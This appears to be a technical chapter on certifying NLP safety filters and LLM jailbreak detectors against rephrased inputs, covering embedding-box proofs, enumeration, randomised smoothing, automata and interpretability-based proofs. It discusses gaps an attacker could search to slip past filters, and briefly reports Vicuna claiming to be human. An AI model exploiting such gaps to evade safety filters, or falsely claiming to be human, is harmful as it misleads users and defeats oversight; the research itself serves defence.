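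However, most vectors do not come from any prompt. Mishra and colleagues call the gaps between vectors that prompts can produce "holes". They studied activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal vectors, and proved that the steered vectors almost surely match no prompt. When they applied the recovery algorithm to steered vectors in three language models, it found no match.

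The theorem does not cover Sentence-BERT or a verifier's counterexamples, but the counting argument applies to both. Searching for a message that matches a counterexample is even harder in ANTONIO's boxes. The counterexample fixes only 30 of the 384 directions, so the search would have to consider all of the infinitely many full sentence vectors consistent with it.

A counterexample can still matter, because if the head is clearly wrong at one vector, it is also wrong at every vector close enough to it, and one of those may represent a real message. Finding out requires searching actual messages.

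### What a box adds to a test

A head-only proof is useful for the unseen messages whose vectors fall inside the verified cubes. One defence of head-only verification is that a proof covers infinitely many vectors and a test set only finitely many, but the number of vectors doesn't measure how useful the proof is, since even the smallest cubes contain infinitely many.

Developers can estimate how many paraphrases fall inside the verified boxes by collecting some that weren't used to draw the boxes. If 600 out of 1,000 fall inside, about 60% of paraphrases from the same source should be covered. The developers could also run the whole filter on those 1,000 messages. It would flag the 600 covered by the proof and probably many of the others, so the measured accuracy can never be lower than the measured coverage. In the study by Casadio and colleagues, the best verified boxes contained 22% of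 the robot variants, while the same head flagged 94% of variants of the test questions.

The proof is more useful than the accuracy figure when someone is deliberately looking for a phrasing that the filter misses. A filter with 94% accuracy still gets 6% of cases wrong, and an attacker can search for those. The proof rules out any misses inside a verified box, however long the attacker searches. The attacker can still search outside the boxes, so the proof helps only if the boxes contain most of the phrasings an attacker might try.

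A filter may not need complete assurance. Kaulen and colleagues describe verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems, and Casadio and colleagues suggest placing one in front of a chatbot to send critical questions to a fixed, rule-based reply. As an alternative, they tested instructing Vicuna itself to give a set answer to identity questions. It did so only 58% of the time and claimed to be human at least five times. A trained classifier head caught 91% of the questions, but that improvement comes from training a classifier and doesn't depend on any proof.

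Training inside the boxes also has benefits that do not depend on verification. It raised the share of identity questions caught among the altered test messages from 72% to 95%. But it also caused more false alarms on the unaltered test set, where the share of flagged messages that were identity questions fell from 96% to 85%.

### Running the whole filter on a list

Enumeration gives exact answers for one-word replacements, and it works for any finite list of messages without needing a box. Each failure it finds is a message that a developer can read and add to the training data.

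Such lists can be long. "Are you a robot?" has 16 characters, counting spaces and the question mark. Inserting any of 26 letters, replacing a character with one of them, deleting a character, or swapping two neighbouring characters gives fewer than 900 messages. Two such edits give about 400,000 messages, which take less than seven minutes to check at 1,000 runs per second. Three give almost 120 million and take about 33 hours. For one or two typos, the list is better than a box because it includes every such message, wherever the encoder places it.

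Listing every message becomes impractical when typos, synonyms and changes of word order combine. A box of embedding vectors could then help, since it can contain far more messages than anyone could run. But someone still has to show that the messages fall inside the box, and running a sample gives only an estimate.

### What a bound on the encoder would have to supply

Extending the proof from vectors to sentences would take three steps. The developer would define a set of messages P′, such as every version of a known question that a list of allowed synonyms can produce. A sound method would then compute a region S′ that contains E(s) for every s in P′. Finally, a verifier would prove that the head is right everywhere in S′. The existing proof for the box S would be enough only if S′ lay inside S.

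The region S′ would also have to be small. Suppose a sound bound shows that no allowed synonym moves any of the 30 coordinates by more than 0.2. The head then has to be right everywhere in a cube that extends 0.2 either way. That cube has about 10¹⁸ times the volume of one that extends 0.05, and even after training, Marabou could prove only 18% of the smaller cubes for the robot questions. A bound four times too loose could therefore make the proof impossible, even if the real sentence vectors hardly move.

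Computing S′ means carrying bounds through all of the encoder's attention layers, which head-only verification was meant to avoid. The third premise therefore depends on the encoder. Without a bound on the encoder, a proof about the head guarantees nothing about messages that nobody has run through the model.

Even a perfect bound would cover only P′. For example, a proof for every string in the R-U-A-Robot grammar would not cover more than half of the identity questions that crowd workers wrote.

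## Guarantees that reach larger transformers, and what they give up

A proof about the head does not cover the encoder, and no verifier can yet propagate useful bounds through an unmodified BERT-base. Other methods can handle larger models, or far more inputs than anyone could run, because they do not give a deterministic proof about the original network. Some change the model, while others guarantee only that some share of answers is correct or give guarantees that have a small chance of being wrong. The exact method for listed substitutions avoids these compromises but covers only a single attention head in the first layer.

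### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an input x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with random noise added, and returns the class that f gives most often. The guarantee applies to g, not to f on its own.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an attacker can move x without changing g's answer. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ, and f returns class A on a noisy copy of x with probability p. The problem is then to find how far the probability of A can fall when the attacker shifts x by a vector δ.

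The proof assumes nothing about f, so it has to allow for the worst classifier consistent with p. That classifier returns A on a set of points with probability p when the noise is centred on x, and with as little probability as possible when it is centred on x + δ. At a point z, the second density divided by the first is

exp((‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖²) / 2σ²).

The squared terms in z cancel, so the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore returns A up to some distance t in that direction and another class beyond it. Along one direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable, so p determines t:

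Φ(t/σ) = p, which gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After the shift, the probability of A is at least

Φ((t − ‖δ‖)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half, and g still returns A, whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). That is the certified radius, in straight-line distance.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. A shift of 0.5 lowers the guaranteed probability from 99% to 91%, and a shift of 1 lowers it to 63%. Some classifiers meet the bound exactly, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

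In practice p is unknown, so the method estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound in the formula. If all n samples return A and the permitted chance of error is 0.1%, the bound is 0.001^(1/n). Reaching a bound of 0.99 takes at least 688 samples. The radius grows slowly after that. With σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 1.23 for 1,000 samples and 1.91 for 100,000.

This calculation does not depend on the size of f. Each sample is one ordinary run of the network, without relaxations or coefficient matrices. Cohen and colleagues certified a 50-layer classifier on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 100,000 samples and 110 seconds per image. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unmodified images, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. They had to train the network on noisy images, because a classifier trained without such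 noise may fail on most of the noisy copies.

Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 1,000 certificates would include at most one false one on average. The deployed system also only approximates g, because it too has to sample. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when no class wins clearly enough, which happened on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often while staying within the certified radius.

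### Noise for words

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes Gaussian noise as ill-defined for tokens, since no word is halfway between "robot" and "doctor". Adding the noise to the embeddings would work mathematically, but the certificate would cover a ball of vectors, which would bring back the embedding gap. Text versions of smoothing therefore randomise the words instead.

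*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with one drawn at random from a set of up to 100 related words. The attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms from a fixed table. Suppose the sets for "robot" and its synonym "machine" share 90 of their 100 words. One can then match the random draws for the original and altered questions 90% of the time, so the share of versions that f flags can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the attacker also changes a second word, and the sets for that word and its synonym overlap by 95%, the difference is at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5 points. If f flags 80% of the random versions of the original question, it must flag at least 65.5% of those of the altered one, so g's answer stays the same.

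If 100 words each had 95% overlap, the product would fall below 1%, making the bound useless for a long text. The method avoids much of this loss because chains of synonyms link many words into groups of 100 or fewer. All words in such a group have the same replacement set, so swapping one for another does not lower the product.

On IMDB film reviews, a smoothed BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% against an attacker who could change every word. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of the unmodified reviews correctly but only 20.1% under one attack. Interval propagation certified 79.74% for a small convolutional network.

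Ye and colleagues used BERT to produce features and trained only the top layer. This is close to the frozen-encoder design, but their guarantee covers the encoder and classifier together and applies to actual texts. Their work appeared three years before *ANTONIO* concluded that verification would have to focus on the classifier. Developers could therefore already get a guarantee that included BERT if they were willing to deploy a smoothed classifier and accept a small chance of error.

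The size of the replacement sets has to be a compromise. With a convolutional network and sets of up to 20 words, accuracy on unmodified reviews was 88%, but certified accuracy was only 66%. With sets of up to 1,000 words, accuracy on unmodified reviews fell to 68% because the random versions of the reviews had lost too much of their meaning, and certified accuracy was 65%.

Synonym tables do not cover insertions or deletions. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) smooths by deleting tokens at random, which can reduce "Are you a robot?" and "Are you really a robot?" to the same shorter string. The resulting certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a certain number of edits. Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so the method adjusts the deletion rate to the length. This increased the median number of texts a certificate covers by up to 30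 orders of magnitude.

This method works poorly on short questions. It deletes each token with probability ψ, so a substituted token survives with probability 1 − ψ and can lower the flagged share by up to that amount. The filter must therefore flag more than 1.5 − ψ of the shortened versions to stay above one half. "Are you a robot?" has five tokens, which are all deleted with probability ψ⁵, and a sensible filter does not flag an empty message. A deletion rate of about 67% leaves the most room for error, but even then the filter must miss less than about 3.5% of the versions, not counting the empty one. Each token survives alone 6.6% of the time, which exceeds that margin, so the filter would have to flag even the word "a" by itself.

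Such a certificate would also be undesirable, because a filter that provably flags every message that differs from "Are you a robot?" in one token must flag "Are you a doctor?" as well.

### Certificates for large language models

The largest models with such certificates are commercial ones that researchers can query but not inspect. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to detect harmful requests. They smoothed the detector by replacing each token with a random one 10% of the time. The number of token substitutions after which the detector would provably still flag a harmful request averaged 2.02 across 50 requests. The same method gave averages of 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B.

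These figures depend on a very low threshold. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives the Gaussian bound for a general threshold τ, and the radius that follows from it is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). In the earlier example, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 1.16 to 1.80. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, so their detector flags a request if roughly one in 22,000 of its random versions looks harmful.

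The reason for such a low value is easiest to see in their other variant, which masks each token with probability 0.1 and gave almost the same average for GPT-4o, 2.00. The original and altered requests look identical only when the masks hide every changed token. For d changes this happens with probability 0.1ᵈ, and the bound is

p′ ≥ p − (1 − 0.1ᵈ),

where p and p′ are the detector's average scores before and after the changes. Even if p is 1, one substitution leaves a guaranteed score of only 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore rules out every certificate, and one of 0.1 would require p to be exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish. At 0.000046 the limit is four substitutions. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six of their configurations with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the average radius was zero.

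A low threshold increases the risk of false alarms, because a few unlucky versions of a harmless message are enough to trigger the detector. The team chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but acknowledges that this does not independently measure the false-alarm rate. Applying the threshold to live messages would also take tens of thousands of runs per message.

Each certificate took a million samples and holds with 99% confidence for a single request. If errors were independent and occurred at the full 1% rate this allows, the chance of at least one false certificate among the 50 would be 39%.

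More samples would not extend these radii far, because a few substitutions can remove the harmful meaning altogether. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens could change in each request before that became possible, and the average was 2.12. They conclude that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of distance in meaning. A good synonym table avoids part of this problem.

The more recent *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports larger radii, but they are better read as estimates than as guarantees. The method masks random words, fills the gaps with synonyms and has ChatGPT-3.5 classify the results. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the reported radii average 1.58 words for film-review sentences and 3.51 for news articles. These radii count changes to a shortened text, because a language model first cuts each text down to its most important words. Changing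 a word in the original could alter which words remain. The proof also assumes that two texts produce the same random version whenever the masks cover all their differences. This holds if the replacements depend only on the visible words, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces.

Models that write text need an additional component because they output responses rather than classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second classifier to judge the responses. The guarantee holds only if that classifier's error rate stays below a known limit.

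### Why querying alone is not enough

A sound verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible message. If it skips one, it cannot distinguish the model from another that answers every other message the same way but fails on that one.

Smoothing needs far fewer runs because it estimates an average. A single bad message changes g's vote only by the probability of drawing that message, which is usually tiny, but the original model may still fail on that message.

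*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model that existing algorithms can analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and a matrix for each token. It processes a string by multiplying a starting vector by each token's matrix in order, then multiplying the result by a final vector to get a number, such as the string's probability.

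The extraction applies to a transformer with a single attention layer. For a given final token, one can compute attention step by step by updating a running sum of the exponentials and a running average of the values. The method then builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, both up to length θ. Each cell contains the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If the table has rank r, meaning that all other rows are weighted sums of the same r rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly on strings up to length θ. Otherwise, a low-rank approximation of the table gives an approximate automaton with bounded error.

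The table grows exponentially with θ. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 900 million rows and as many columns. At 1,000 runs per second, filling the table would take about 26 million years, while running the model on every message of one or two tokens would take ten days. The extraction is therefore useful only if someone finds a way to build the automaton from a small part of the table. Its developers name this as future work and have not applied the method to a real transformer.

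A second procedure tests whether a model's outputs match a given automaton, and it works for any model that one can sample. If the test accepts at a tolerance of 0.1, the differences between the two probability distributions, added up over all strings, total less than 0.1 with a chosen level of confidence. The model could still produce a forbidden answer up to 5% of the time, even if the automaton never does. The number of samples needed grows with the number of possible strings, so this test is equally impractical for a realistic vocabulary.

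### Proofs from the model's weights

A verifier that can read the weights is not subject to the query limit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how small transformers solve a task and used this to shorten proofs of their performance. Each model reads k whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. It has one attention head and no feed-forward network or normalisation. For k = 4 it has about 8,300 parameters, only twice as many as a safeNLP head.

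The theorem gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs, not just those near a particular input. For k = 4 there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, and a computer can run the model on all of them, but for k = 20 there are about 10³⁶, too many to check this way.

Studying the weights showed that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to. A shorter proof needs only part of this structure. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model picks the largest number over each smaller number separately, it also picks it over a mixture of them. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Even shorter proofs group small numbers together or approximate products of weight matrices, with an allowance for the worst possible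 error. The table gives averages over 151 models with k = 4.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two matrix products | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same approximations with cruder error bounds | 2²² | 0.0003% |

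Checking only the sequences with at most three different numbers takes about one four-millionth of the operations needed to run every sequence. The difference grows with k, because the number of operations increases exponentially with k for running every sequence, but only with k² for the shorter proof. Understanding the model can therefore replace much of the computation. However, the shorter proof doesn't rule out errors on up to 4.7% of the inputs, and an attacker could look for those inputs.

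Larger models are again hard to verify because worst-case error bounds are too loose. Attention scores come from a product of several weight matrices, each of which can be approximated very simply with only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became useless. Linear bound propagation has the same problem with attention. The problem may get worse with depth, because there may be no short explanation of why errors cancel across layers.

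### A circuit built to be verified

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2 small. The proof concerns a circuit, a small set of components that together perform one task, in this case closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double.

Somani first looked for such circuits in an already simplified model. It used sparsemax and a variant of the ReLU, and further training had removed all 25 normalisations with almost no loss in language-modelling performance. Sparse circuits came close but were not exact. The best one for quotation marks, with 17 connections, got 511 of 512 new prompts right. On a similar task with brackets, the circuit got all 512 right only when it included all 144 attention heads.

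Somani therefore constructed a circuit by replacing two attention heads with short programs that choose positions based on the tokens and their order, then retraining only the matrices that carry the programs' output. The final circuit has three connections and runs from the embeddings through the first feed-forward network and one program head to the scores for the two marks. Because the program replaces attention, the circuit contains no products of queries and keys.

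For each of 1,280 listed prompts, the verifier proved in exact arithmetic that the circuit chooses the right mark. It also proved that the choice does not depend on the quoted content, that each connection is necessary for some prompts, and that the answer stays the same when each entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01. The check took 67 seconds. Only the property about changes to the final vector covers infinitely many points, and because a single linear step follows that vector, its proof is the worst-corner calculation for a linear head. The verifier proved the other properties by evaluating a finite list of cases.

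The theorem does not cover the original GPT-2, other prompts or brackets, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. It also doesn't fully explain the modified model. With both program heads removed, that model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it has another way to reach the answer.

### For which model, on which inputs, with what certainty

| Method | Model that the guarantee covers | Inputs | Certainty |
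|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only proof | the head, without its encoder | every vector in a box | certain |
| Synonym smoothing (Ye and colleagues) | a smoothed BERT classifier | every combination of listed synonyms | small chance of error per text |
| Token smoothing (Chen and colleagues) | a smoothed GPT-4o detector | any two or so token substitutions | 99% per request |
| Compact proof (Gross and colleagues) | the original model, about 8,300 parameters | all sequences, with a guaranteed share correct | certain |
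| Solver-checked circuit (Somani) | a constructed circuit in a modified model of GPT-2's size | 1,280 prompts | certain |
| Automaton test | any model one can sample, in theory | the output distribution as a whole | a chosen probability |

For the chatbot's filter, synonym smoothing comes closest to providing a guarantee about messages that covers a full-sized encoder. Whether it is worth using depends on the length of the message. If each of the four words in "Are you a robot?" has ten allowed forms, there are 10,000 versions, and the original filter can check them all in ten seconds at 1,000 runs per second. This gives an exact answer about the unmodified model, while a smoothing certificate with 100,000 samples takes ten times as long and has a chance of error. A twenty-word message has 10²⁰ versions, far too many to run, but smoothing still needs only 100,000 samples.
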